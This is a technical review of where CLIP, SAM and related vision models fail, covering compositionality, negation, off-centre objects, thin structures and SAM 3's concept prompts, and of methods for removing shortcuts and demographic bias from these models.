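A zero-shot score also depends on how different the wrong answers are from the right one. In the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford and colleagues tested it on 515 images from surveillance cameras. CLIP chose the right description of the scene from at least six options for 91.8% of the images. The researchers then added a caption that was nearly right, such as "parking lot with red car" for a picture of a white car. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the nearly right caption 40.7% of the time.

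Both tests used the same images and model. The first score showed that CLIP could tell a car park from a school campus, but a user might have taken it to mean that CLIP could describe surveillance footage accurately.

Near misses are especially difficult when both captions contain the same words. CLIP represents each caption and each image as a single vector, and the simplest way to represent several things in one vector is to add their vectors. If "horse" is (1, 0, 0), "eats" is (0, 1, 0) and "grass" is (0, 0, 1), then "the horse eats the grass" and "the grass eats the horse" both add up to (1, 1, 1), and no image can match one better than the other.

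A single vector can avoid this if it also records who does what, for example with separate directions for "horse as eater" and "horse as eaten". But 1,000 objects and 50 relations allow about 50 million statements like "the horse eats the grass", so the model would have to learn a general way of encoding roles. Training does little to reward this, because if only one caption in a batch mentions both a horse and grass, those two words are enough to find the right image.

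*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation by shuffling the words of every caption in two standard image-search benchmarks. Most models, including CLIP, lost little accuracy. CLIP's training task is also a search for matching pairs, so a model can do well at it without using word order.

The same paper introduced ARO, a benchmark with over 50,000 cases that do require word order. In the relation test, the model chooses between captions such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". The attribute test swaps descriptions, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". Two more tests ask for the original caption among four scrambled versions. The researchers also fine-tuned CLIP with swapped captions as extra wrong answers and very similar images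 in the same batch, and called the result NegCLIP:

| ARO test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO captions | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k captions | 20% | 59% | 91% |

With two options, a model that identified the right answer in 24% of cases and picked at random in the rest would score 62%. BLIP, another type of model, reached 88% on attributes, so not all image-text models have this weakness.

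A model trained on swapped captions, as NegCLIP was, can improve its score by learning to reject odd sentences. For example, "the grass is eating the horse" is absurd whatever the picture shows. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the captions from ARO and two similar benchmarks to text-only models that rate plausibility or grammar. These models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks. NegCLIP's large gains may therefore overstate how much of the problem harder wrong answers solve.

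SugarCrepe, the corrected benchmark, was built in three steps:

1. ChatGPT rewrote each true caption into a fluent and sensible but different one.
2. People removed any rewritten caption that also fitted the image.
3. The researchers selected examples so that the false caption was rated more plausible or grammatical than the true one as often as the reverse.

After the third step, the two text-only ratings no longer reveal the answer. Training with swapped captions brought only limited improvements on this benchmark, and Hsieh and colleagues conclude that earlier results greatly overestimated its benefits. The 17 CLIP models still had difficulty with combinations.

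An average score on SugarCrepe can also hide this problem. Only 912 of its 7,512 examples swap two parts of a caption. The others replace a word or add something, so a model can often identify the false caption because it mentions something that isn't in the picture. The swap examples should therefore be scored separately.

### Negation

Captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture, so the contrastive loss does little to teach CLIP what "no" means in "a street with no cars". If the caption's vector is roughly the sum of its words' vectors, "cars" moves it closer to the vectors of pictures with cars, and a search for empty streets may return busy ones.

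SugarCrepe leaves out negation because a text-only model could find the false caption by looking for "no" or "not". NegBench, which Alhamoud and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests negation by having models search for images with queries that exclude something and choose between captions that state what is present or absent. CLIP-type models often did no better than guessing. Fine-tuning CLIP on millions of artificial captions with negation improved the results, so a lack of suitable training examples is probably part of the cause.

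### Objects away from the centre

Not all of these failures involve language. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, found that CLIP often misses an object near the edge of a picture, even when it is clearly visible. They used photographs of a small object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. The model had to choose between the small object, the furniture, both, and an unrelated answer, with "both" as the correct choice. Objects on the furniture were usually near the centre of the picture, and the others were usually further out. Some of the results for 17 models, starting with the smallest difference:

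| Model | Centre | Off-centre | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% | 17.5 |
| SigLIP at 512 pixels | 97.1% | 69.6% | 27.5 |
| NegCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 50.4% | 22.6% | 27.8 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% | 31.0 |
| SuperCLIP, ViT-L/16 | 60.9% | 11.8% | 49.1 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 65.7% | 10.5% | 55.2 |
| EVA02, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 89.5% | 33.5% | 56.0 |

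All 17 models did worse on off-centre objects, by 17.5 to 56 points. Guessing would give 25%, so a score of 10.5% means the model systematically chose a wrong answer, probably the furniture alone. SuperCLIP was designed to capture finer detail, but it had one of the larger drops.

The objects in these photographs vary in more than position, since one under a table may also be partly hidden or in shadow. To isolate the effect of position, Chew and colleagues placed small pictures of fixed size on textured backgrounds, either in the central cell of a grid or in its outer ring. Accuracy was still lower in the outer ring.

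They attribute the problem to the step that combines the patch tokens into one vector. When they used SpLiCE to describe image embeddings in words, "dog" appeared for a dog in the centre but not for one at the edge. Attention maps from the last layer showed the class token attending mostly to the centre, while some patch tokens still attended to objects further out. This suggests that the encoder detects the object but loses that information when it combines the patch tokens. However, these are selected examples, and attention weights don't measure importance.

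Changing the input or the computation is a better test. When the researchers drew red boxes around objects that a separate detector had found, off-centre accuracy rose from 33.5% to 73.5% for the EVA02 model in the table but fell from 31.9% to 21.8% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

In another test, they stopped the class token from attending to itself in the last layer and scaled up its attention to the patches to compensate. They report that this helped more consistently. But the scaling multiplies every patch's weight by the same factor, so it doesn't shift attention from the centre to the edge. If it helps, part of the problem may be information the class token accumulated in earlier layers. This explanation can't apply directly to SigLIP, which has no class token.

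The paper doesn't trace the bias to the training data. A plausible cause is that photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and captions tend to name the subject.

### Do multimodal language models inherit these faults?

A chatbot built on CLIP's image encoder doesn't necessarily have all of these weaknesses. In systems such as LLaVA, the language model processes the question directly, so it doesn't depend on CLIP's text encoder for word order or negation. It also receives the patch tokens, which may still hold information about an off-centre object that the class token has lost. The weaknesses most likely to remain are those caused by visual details that are missing from the patch tokens as well.

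*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024) introduced the MMVP benchmark, which tests whether models notice visual details that CLIP can miss. It uses 150 pairs of images that CLIP represents almost identically, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, but that DINOv2 represents differently, with a similarity below 0.6. For example, a dog might face left in one image and right in the other. Each pair has a question with two possible answers, and a model gets credit only if it is right about both images, so guessing would score 25%. People scored 95.7%, GPT-4V, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 38.7%, and LLaVA-1.5 did about as well as guessing.

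The LLaVA result fits the idea that the language model can't recover what CLIP leaves out. GPT-4V's score is weaker evidence because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its image encoder. Both scores are from early 2024, so they are a poor guide to current models.

Qu and Xie tested whether word combinations affect the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5. They trained a version with an image encoder trained on LAION-400M and calculated the average PMI of the words in each question and its correct answer. On open-ended questions about photographs, accuracy was 15 points higher for the 5% of questions with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The gap was also 15 points on questions about text in images. With OpenAI's CLIP as the encoder, the gaps were 13 points for photographs and 10 for text in images.

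They conclude that biases in CLIP carry over to the systems built on it. But the language model was also trained on text in which brooms appear with floors more often than with muffins, so it may be less accurate on unusual answers regardless of the encoder's output. Both versions of LLaVA use this language model, which could explain why their results are so similar. Repeating the test with DINOv2 as the encoder would help to separate the two causes, because DINOv2 was trained without captions.

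The study also reports that LLaVA tends to answer "yes" when the words in a question often occur together, whatever the picture shows. The evidence comes from questions whose correct answer is "yes", so a higher rate of "yes" could equally mean that the model recognised familiar combinations better. Questions about common pairs that are absent from the picture, such as a broom on a floor when the picture shows an empty floor, would distinguish bias from better recognition.

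## Where SAM's masks fail

The original SAM can outline the wrong object, outline only part of the right one or draw the boundary in the wrong place. It can't mislabel an object, because it doesn't assign labels. SAM 3 accepts phrases as prompts, so it can also miss an object the user asks for or mark one that isn't there.

### How a confident mask can be wrong

Researchers usually score a mask by its intersection over union (IoU) with the correct mask, which is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. For example, a cup might cover 100 pixels and the predicted mask 110, with 90 of those on the cup. Together the two masks cover 100 + 110 − 90 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 90/120 = 0.75.

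SAM ranks its three candidate masks by their predicted IoU. Suppose a user clicks on a shirt but wants the whole person, who covers 1,000 pixels. With made-up predictions:

| Candidate | Pixels | Predicted IoU | True IoU with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo on the shirt | 20 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Shirt | 300 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Person | 950 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

A click on a rider's shirt button could mean the button, the shirt, the rider, or the rider and horse together. Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues settled on three candidate masks because nested objects are seldom more than three deep. In this example, SAM ranks the shirt first. The high predicted score is reasonable, since the mask fits the shirt well, but a single click doesn't reveal which object the user wants.

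*SAMRefiner* (2025), a method for cleaning up rough masks, reports that choosing candidates by predicted IoU gives worse masks than choosing by true IoU. To address this, the method retrains only the scoring part of SAM, so that the candidate closest to the user's rough mask tends to score highest.

More clicks also help. Carion and colleagues compared three generations of SAM on 37 datasets. SAM 2, released in 2024, extended the model to video, and SAM 2.1 is an update of it. The table gives average IoU, multiplied by 100:

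| Model | 1 click | 3 clicks | 5 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 58.5 | 77.0 | 82.1 |
| SAM 2.1 | 66.4 | 80.3 | 84.3 |
| SAM 3 | 66.1 | 81.3 | 85.1 |

With one click, SAM 3 is no better than SAM 2.1. Two more clicks add 15 points, though some of that gain comes from correcting edges rather than identifying the right object.

### Thin, branching and low-contrast objects

Some errors remain even when the prompt is clear. Zhang, Konz and colleagues (2024) tested SAM, SAM 2 and HQ-SAM, a version of SAM adapted to thin structures, in *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models*. They drew a tight box around each object, added clicks when the images were real photographs, and used whichever candidate mask best matched the correct one, so ambiguous prompts and poor ranking of the candidates can't explain much of the error they found.

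SAM's average IoU was only about 0.05 for retinal blood vessels and 0.2 for roads in satellite images. Its main error was filling in the gaps between branches. If vessels occupy a tenth of a region and SAM marks the whole region, the IoU is 0.1, even though the mask contains every vessel.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much an object branches using the contour pixel rate (CPR), the share of its pixels that are fewer than five steps from the background. A square of 100 × 100 pixels has a CPR of 15%, while a line eight pixels wide has a CPR of 100%, so CPR reflects thinness as well as branching. A second measure, based on how the object's density varies at small and large scales, gave similar but weaker results.

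They also measured how easily a simple classifier can distinguish an object's texture from that of its immediate surroundings. The table shows rank correlations with IoU, averaged over six models:

| Objects | CPR | Texture contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in cluttered videos (MOSE) | −0.94 | 0.82 |
| Fences | −0.86 | 0.86 |
| Branches | −0.84 | 0.70 |
| Logs | −0.82 | 0.38 |
| Finely detailed objects (DIS5K) | −0.69 | not reported |
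| Hangers | −0.61 | 0.83 |
| Antennas | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| Wires | −0.22 | 0.68 |
| Deer on wildlife cameras | not reported | 0.32 |

Masks were usually worse for objects with a high CPR or low texture contrast. The correlations were weak for the antennas and wires, possibly because their CPR varies little. Zhang and colleagues averaged small groups of similar objects before computing the correlations, which therefore don't show how well either measure predicts mask quality for a single object.

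Photographs of fences and branches differ in many ways besides shape, so the researchers also cut vessel and road shapes out of existing masks and filled them with plain textures. On these images, the correlation between CPR and IoU was −0.92 for SAM and almost as strong for SAM 2, so the newer model has the same weakness.

Fine-tuning SAM on up to 1,024 finely detailed images raised its average IoU, but branching objects still scored lower than other objects, even on the images used for fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation, but they retrained only the mask decoder, so retraining the image encoder might still help. Networks trained from scratch on the same kinds of images did not fail as sharply, so the objects aren't inherently too difficult. Zhang and colleagues suspect that SAM's training photographs contained few branching objects. They did not test SAM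 3.

### Texture or shape?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAM relies mainly on texture, which agrees with a 2023 finding. In one experiment, SAM's masks got worse as they made the textures of 484 objects and their backgrounds more similar. SAM did better when they also distorted the objects' shapes than when they left them intact. This suggests that a familiar outline helped SAM little, but the distortion also changed the texture and may have made the objects stand out more.

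*TextureSAM* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about SAM 2. It found that the model did poorly on images in which texture separates the regions, and attributes this to a bias towards shape. Both results could be right if the models need visible contrast at the boundary and an outline that looks like an object's. That would explain trouble with both an animal that blends into its background, which lacks the contrast, and a patch of rough ground beside smooth ground, which lacks the outline. Neither study tests this explanation directly. *TextureSAM* also reports that fine-tuning on altered textures improves results on texture-based images but somewhat reduces general performance.

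### Medical images

SAM's results on medical images depend heavily on the target and the type of prompt. *Segment Anything Is Not Always Perfect* (2023) tested the original SAM on polyps and skin lesions using clicks, boxes and an "everything" mode that outlines whatever SAM finds. The everything mode returned nothing for one of the skin lesions shown. The study used the correct mask to choose among SAM's candidate masks, so a doctor without the correct mask would probably get worse results.

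CT scans are harder to process because an organ extends through many slices, and SAM 2 isn't designed for 3D volumes. In *Automatic Segmentation of 3D CT scans with SAM2 using a zero-shot approach*, López Escoriza and Amargant Alvarez (2026) treated the slices as video frames so that SAM 2's memory could carry an outline from one slice to the next. They compared ways of prompting on 500 scans and ran the best one on 2,500. SAM 2 produced coherent 3D masks without fine-tuning, but only with a carefully designed procedure.

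SAM 3 improves on this when users mark the target. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) cites a comparison on 3D scans in which SAM 3 beat SAM 2 on most tasks using only geometric prompts, such as clicks and boxes.

Text prompts are much less reliable. *Medical SAM3* (2026) calls the original SAM 3's performance on polyps a "catastrophic failure" when the model received only the target's name. Fine-tuning all of SAM 3's weights on medical images produced Dice scores of 87.9% and 86.1% on two polyp datasets left out of training. Dice is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two masks' areas, which gives a higher score than IoU when masks partly overlap. The cup mask above would score 0.86 instead of 0.75. Fine-tuning can therefore close much of the gap for polyps, but this doesn't contradict the result on branching objects,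 which have a different problem.

### SAM 3: is it here, and where is it?

Carion and colleagues presented SAM 3 at ICLR 2026. Given a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", the model outlines every matching object. It makes 200 proposals per image and scores each one.

Deciding whether a picture contains a bus requires the whole scene, while outlining a particular bus requires local detail. SAM 3 handles the yes-or-no decision with a presence token, a learned vector that produces one probability for the entire image. The final score of proposal i is

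$$s_i=P(i\text{ matches, if the concept is present})\times P(\text{concept is present})$$

SAM 3 multiplies each proposal's score by the presence probability and returns a mask only if the product is at least 0.5. If the presence probability is 0.5, SAM 3 therefore rejects a proposal that scores 0.9, because the product is 0.45. A presence probability below 0.5 rules out every proposal, whatever its score.

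The training data include hard negatives, phrases for things that are absent from a picture but for which an earlier version of SAM 3 drew masks anyway. Carion and colleagues tested the effect of these phrases and of the presence token separately. They measured recognition by the correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers and the correct ones, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored the masks only on images that contain the object, and the overall score is the product of the two:

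| Training set-up | Recognition | Masks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without presence token | 0.77 | 65.4 | 50.7 |
| With presence token | 0.82 | 63.4 | 52.2 |
| No hard negatives | 0.44 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| 30 hard negatives per image | 0.68 | 62.8 | 43.0 |

The two experiments used different training runs, so only rows within each pair are comparable. Hard negatives greatly improved recognition but barely affected the masks. The presence token improved recognition less and slightly lowered the mask score.

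The full SAM 3 model scores 54.1 overall, more than double the best earlier system but well below the 72.8 estimated for people. Recognition and mask quality contribute about equally to the gap with people. The score rose by 7.2 points when a separately trained language model, rather than SAM 3, decided whether the requested object was in the image.

Carion and colleagues say that SAM 3 has trouble with specialised concepts, such as aircraft types and medical terms, and with unusual kinds of images, such as thermal ones. They note that the earlier versions were so widely usable because they could outline unnamed objects in new kinds of images, and that recognising new concepts is harder. SAM 3 also accepts only simple phrases with one or two attributes. According to Meta, it needs help from a language model to handle a prompt such as "the second to last book from the right on the top shelf".

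Meta reports that SAM 3.1, the March 2026 update, runs about seven times as fast with 128 objects and gets better results on six of seven video benchmarks. These gains are in tracking and don't address the limits on concepts and phrases.

### Does naming objects bring in CLIP's errors?

*The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) argues that text prompts make segmentation a semantic problem rather than a spatial one, so accuracy depends on how well the model connects words with images. SAM 3's encoders were trained like CLIP's, but on 5.4 billion image-text pairs, so they could have similar weaknesses. Unlike CLIP, though, SAM 3 was also trained to reject wrong descriptions, using hard negatives.

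Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tested whether SAM 3 rejects misleading prompts. They used an image generator to change an object's surface, surroundings or material while keeping its outline, then prompted SAM 3 with a plausible but wrong description. They also tested a system in which the language model GPT-5.5 uses SAM 3 as a tool and checks its masks:

| Change | Example of a wrong prompt | Images | SAM 3 accepts | With GPT-5.5 |
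|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | "giraffe" for a suitcase with giraffe markings | 1,111 | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| Surroundings | "polar bear" for a teddy bear in snow | 593 | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| Material | "real airplane" for an airplane-shaped cloud | 442 | 66.3% | 29.2% |
| All | | 2,146 | 21.2% | 13.5% |

Nearly all the false masks covered the edited object, so a well-drawn outline is not evidence that the description is right. Changes of material account for a fifth of the images but almost two thirds of the errors. In 37.8% of these cases, SAM 3 accepted the wrong description and also failed to outline the object when given the right one.

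SAM 3 may be failing to use the word "real", much as CLIP often fails to capture how attributes and objects fit together. But people also call a sculpture of a dove a dove, so whether this counts as an error depends partly on how strictly one reads the prompt. The low error rate for changed surroundings is more encouraging, since CLIP often relies on background as a shortcut. The test uses deliberately misleading prompts, so 21.2% is not an estimate of how often SAM 3 masks objects that aren't there in ordinary use.

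SAM 3 also makes the opposite error, rejecting objects that are present. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, compared its answers with an internal map that marks every pixel matching the phrase, read before the presence score can suppress it. Every test image contained the target:

| Prompt | Images where SAM 3 returns a mask | IoU of the internal map |
|---|---|---|
| "glass" | 93% | 0.878 |
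| "see-through object" | 1% | 0.840 |
| The animal's name | 67% | 0.797 |
| "camouflaged animal" | 6% | 0.767 |

When asked for see-through objects, SAM 3 located them almost as well as when asked for glass, but it nearly always reported that there were none. In all 18 pairs of prompts that Wu and colleagues compared, SAM 3 accepted the plain noun more often than the descriptive phrase. CLIP is also sensitive to wording, but with SAM 3 the wording can determine whether the user gets a good mask or none. SAM 3.1 accepted and rejected almost the same kinds of prompts as SAM 3.

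### What researchers know about SAM's internal features

Researchers have published far less about SAM's internal features than about those of CLIP and DINOv2, the focus of most sparse-autoencoder studies. The clearest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who prompted SAM 3 with "camouflaged object" on a set of camouflaged animals and set the presence probability to 1, leaving everything else unchanged. The average IoU of the output rose from 0.010 to 0.469, close to the internal map's 0.473. The model had therefore located many of the animals, but its presence decision was blocking the result. However, fixing the probability at 1 for every prompt would prevent SAM 3 from using it to reject absent objects.

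The evidence is weaker for the earlier models. Zhang and colleagues found that SAM's attention splits into small, separate areas on branching objects. This fits their view that SAM treats dense branches as texture, but attention maps alone can't establish the cause. Zhang and colleagues call for work to identify the components responsible.

Carion and colleagues trained versions of SAM 3 with different encoders, which provides indirect evidence about its features. Replacing the matched text encoder with one trained separately from the image encoder lowered the overall score from 43.2 to 38.1. Replacing the image encoder with DINOv2 as well lowered it to 35.3. SAM 3 therefore benefits from image features that already correspond to words, and researchers might be able to describe these features with the text-based methods developed for CLIP. The original SAM's image encoder has no matching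 text encoder, so researchers would have to name its features by looking at example images, as they do for DINOv2.

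## Removing a bias or shortcut from a trained model

Developers can repair CLIP by changing the text prompts, editing the final embedding, switching off parts of the network or training on different data. These repairs can involve trade-offs like the one in SAM 3, where overriding the presence decision recovers missed objects but stops the model from rejecting absent ones. If understanding CLIP's internal parts helps to repair it, methods that change those parts should work better than methods that change only its inputs or outputs.

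### Choosing a prompt for each image

SAGE, the method of Ye and colleagues, changes only the wording of the prompts. For each image, it tries 80 standard templates and computes the gap between the highest and lowest class similarity under each one. It then classifies the image with the template that gives the largest gap. SAGE needs no training, and nobody has to name the shortcut. The table shows averages over five CLIP-type models:

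| Prompt | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.1% | 36.7% | 81.1% | 75.3% |
| One random template | 87.8% | 40.1% | 79.8% | 74.9% |
| All 80 templates | 89.7% | 36.2% | 80.2% | 73.2% |
| SAGE | 88.9% | 44.9% | 83.4% | 80.6% |

SAGE raises worst-group accuracy on both benchmarks without lowering average accuracy. But on Waterbirds, a random template alone gives 3.4 of the 8.2 points gained, and CLIP's ResNet-50 version does worse with SAGE (41.3%) than with a random template (45.8%). Ye and colleagues also chose to use one template per image, rather than several, after comparing results on the same two benchmarks.

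The explanation given for SAGE is that a shortcut narrows the gap between class similarities by pulling an image towards the wrong class, but this pull can also widen the gap. Suppose a waterbird on land has similarities of 0.26 to "waterbird" and 0.24 to "landbird" under one template, and 0.22 and 0.27 under another. SAGE chooses the second template because its gap is larger, and misclassifies the bird. The rule can't distinguish a gap caused by the bird from one caused by the background, although templates with larger gaps did tend to have higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

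### Subtracting a direction from the embedding

If someone can name the shortcut, they can try to remove it from the embedding. Let **b** be a vector of length 1 that represents the shortcut, for example the difference between the text embeddings of "water background" and "land background", scaled to length 1. Projection removes the part of an embedding **z** that lies along **b**:

$$\mathbf{z}'=\mathbf{z}-(\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{b})\,\mathbf{b}$$

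Here is a made-up example in two dimensions. The first number describes the bird (positive for a waterbird) and the second the background (positive for water). The classifier computes 0.8 times the first number plus 0.6 times the second, and answers "waterbird" if the result is positive:

| Image | Embedding | Original score | Score with **b** = (0, 1) | Score with **b** = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
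| Waterbird on water | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.11 (wrong) |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −2) | −0.4 (wrong) | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 2) | 0.4 (wrong) | −0.8 | −0.56 |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −2) | −2.0 | −0.8 | 0.11 (wrong) |

Removing the exact background direction, (0, 1), makes all four answers right. The direction (0.6, 0.8) also contains some information about the bird, which is likely if waterbirds and water often appear in the same captions. Removing it corrects the two unusual combinations but makes the classifier fail on the two common ones.

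RoboShot (Adila et al., 2024) uses a language model to suggest shortcuts, then projects them out of the image embedding. In tests by Ye and colleagues, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.7% to 41.5% but lowered average accuracy from 84.1% to 71.4%. On CelebA, both accuracies rose by three to four percentage points.

Projection can also be applied to text embeddings to make image searches less biased, but removing a gender direction this way doesn't guarantee balanced results. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for one such method, by Chuang and colleagues. Gender skew (MaxSkew × 100) fell from 22.9 to 15.4 for searches with adjectives, but rose from 33.7 to 37.4 for occupations and from 33.8 to 52.0 for stereotypes.

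Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* that projection distorts the embedding space. They leave the embeddings unchanged and instead adjust the similarities, lowering an image's similarity to a prompt such as "a waterbird with a land background" if the image lies far from reference images of that group. They report gains in both worst-group and average accuracy. The method doesn't update CLIP's weights, but users must name the shortcut and provide a small, balanced set of reference images for every combination of class and shortcut.

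Zhao and colleagues instead learn the directions from the images. They reduce the CLIP embeddings to 50 orthogonal directions, rotated so that each image depends strongly on only a few. Text descriptions then help identify the directions that represent backgrounds, and the method rebuilds each embedding without those directions. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.1% to 60.7%, and average accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 directions gave a worst-group accuracy of only 39.0%, so almost all of the worst-group gain came from removing the background directions.

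Results on other datasets were weaker. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy widened slightly. The researchers had named eyeglasses as the shortcut there, whereas tests on CelebA usually treat gender as the shortcut. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs with 182 classes, accuracy rose from 6.2% to 18.8%. But accuracy averaged over the classes was only 0.6%, about what random guessing would give, so the increase may come from predicting a few common animals more often.

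### Switching off attention heads

Gandelsman and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 25 points by switching off the heads that TextSpan linked to places. This was far more than they gained by switching off random heads, so knowing what the heads did clearly helped in this case.

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) applied Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition to biases about people. They used an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 to classify 25,416 photographs of people from the FACET dataset into 42 professions. They compared each attention head's average output for a profession with the text embeddings of that profession and of words such as "woman" or "elderly". They flagged heads that were relevant to the profession and aligned more strongly with one demographic group than with any other.

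They measured bias by Cramér's V, which is 0 if the predicted profession doesn't depend on a person's group and 1 if the dependence is complete. They compared people with the same true profession and averaged V over the professions with significant differences:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Gender bias (V) | Age bias (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 | 0.224 |
| 4 flagged for gender | 64.72% | 0.362 | – |
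| 4 random, same layers | 64.16% | 0.381 | – |
| 3 flagged for age | 64.50% | – | 0.222 |
| 3 random, same layers | 63.87% | – | 0.226 |

The four gender heads are about 1% of the model's 384 heads. Switching them off reduced gender bias by 5%, so most of it remained. The effect was much larger for some professions, especially doctors:

| Heads switched off | Women labelled "doctor" | Women labelled "nurse" | Men labelled "doctor" | Men labelled "nurse" |
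|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| Head 4 in the last layer | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| All four | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

One head accounts for most of this improvement, and TextSpan's descriptions of it include "A photo of a woman". But accuracy on actual nurses fell by 5.4 points. Of the 19 professions with significant gender bias, 11 improved and 7 got worse. Yasser and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to locate bias rather than remove it.

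The study could not localise age bias. The model recognised 89.3% of young guards but only 44.8% of older ones, and switching off the three age heads did not change the figure for older guards. That group has only 29 photographs, but the overall change was also tiny. One of the three age heads was also the head most responsible for gender bias, and switching it off alone made age bias among guards slightly worse. The study did not test race, and FACET has too few non-binary people for separate statistics.

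The researchers chose the thresholds for flagging heads by trying 2,400 combinations on the same photographs. They kept the combination with the lowest bias among those that did not reduce accuracy, so the fact that accuracy did not fall was a condition of the search rather than a finding. They did not run a similar search for the random heads, but the drop in gender bias was over nine times the standard deviation between random sets, so the search alone is unlikely to explain it.

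### Suppressing features

A head can have several roles, so switching it off may remove useful information along with the bias. SAEs offer smaller parts to edit. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 49,152 features on each layer of a ViT-B/32. They first measured steerability, which is how precisely a feature can change CLIP's output. They set a feature to a high value on every patch and recorded how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. Averaged over images, the score is

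$$S=\sum_{w}\left(\tilde{p}_w-p_w\right)^2$$

where p_w and p̃_w are the probabilities of word w before and after the change. If the original probability is spread thinly over many words and all of it moves to "dragon", S is close to 1. If it moves evenly to ten words, S is about 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

Of 12,000 features sampled from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) were steerable at a threshold of 0.1. The share was generally 10–15% in the deeper layers. About 100 of the sampled features moved nearly all the probability to one word. The rest either had little effect or spread probability over many words, though the vocabulary may have lacked the right word for some of these features.

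Joseph and colleagues report that SAE features give access to about 550 words, compared with 50 for ordinary neurons. The SAE has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons, and the comparison sampled a quarter of each, or about 12,000 features and 192 neurons. A neuron was therefore more likely than a feature to add a word, and the SAE's advantage comes from having more features.

To remove a shortcut, they selected the features that were more active on images with the shortcut than on images without it, and set them to zero. They chose the cut-off on validation images and measured accuracy on separate test images. In their version of CelebA, CLIP classifies gender and blond hair is the shortcut:

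| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Worst group | Worst group if others may lose up to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 92.8% → 93.6% | 77.8% → 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | 68.8% → 72.0% | 22.4% → 24.6% | 36.6% |

Under the stricter rule, average accuracy did not fall, but the gains were small. The CelebA scores are consistent with a worst group of 180 photographs, which would mean that six more were classified correctly. These results also come from the best of 12 layers, and the best layer differed between the two benchmarks. The last column shows that larger gains came with lower accuracy on other groups.

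The same approach worked better against written words. Joseph and colleagues selected features by comparing ordinary photographs with copies that had a misleading word added. They switched off 495 features in the last layer, about 1% of the total, which lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. They then tested the model on three sets of photographs with misleading words, which they had not used to choose the settings. For comparison, they tested Defense-Prefix, a method that adds a learned token before the class name and leaves the image encoder unchanged:

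| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features off | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The SAE method was better than the prefix on only one of the three sets, by one point, so editing the image encoder was no more effective overall than changing the text input. But the two methods can be combined, and on one set the combination was clearly better than either alone.

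DebiasLens, the method of An and colleagues, uses an SAE to reduce bias about people. They train the SAE on face photographs without labels, then use labels to find features that are active on at least 90% of one group's photographs but not on those of other groups. They switch off the strongest such feature for each group and mix the SAE's output **v̂** with the original embedding **v**:

$$\mathbf{v}'=\alpha\hat{\mathbf{v}}+(1-\alpha)\mathbf{v}$$

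They usually set α to 0.6, after comparing results at different values. To check whether the chosen features matter, they also switched off random features. The table shows MaxSkew for CLIP's image encoder, multiplied by 100:

| Bias | Random features off | Matching features off |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| Race | 61.0 | 55.8 |
| Age | 95.8 | 83.2 |

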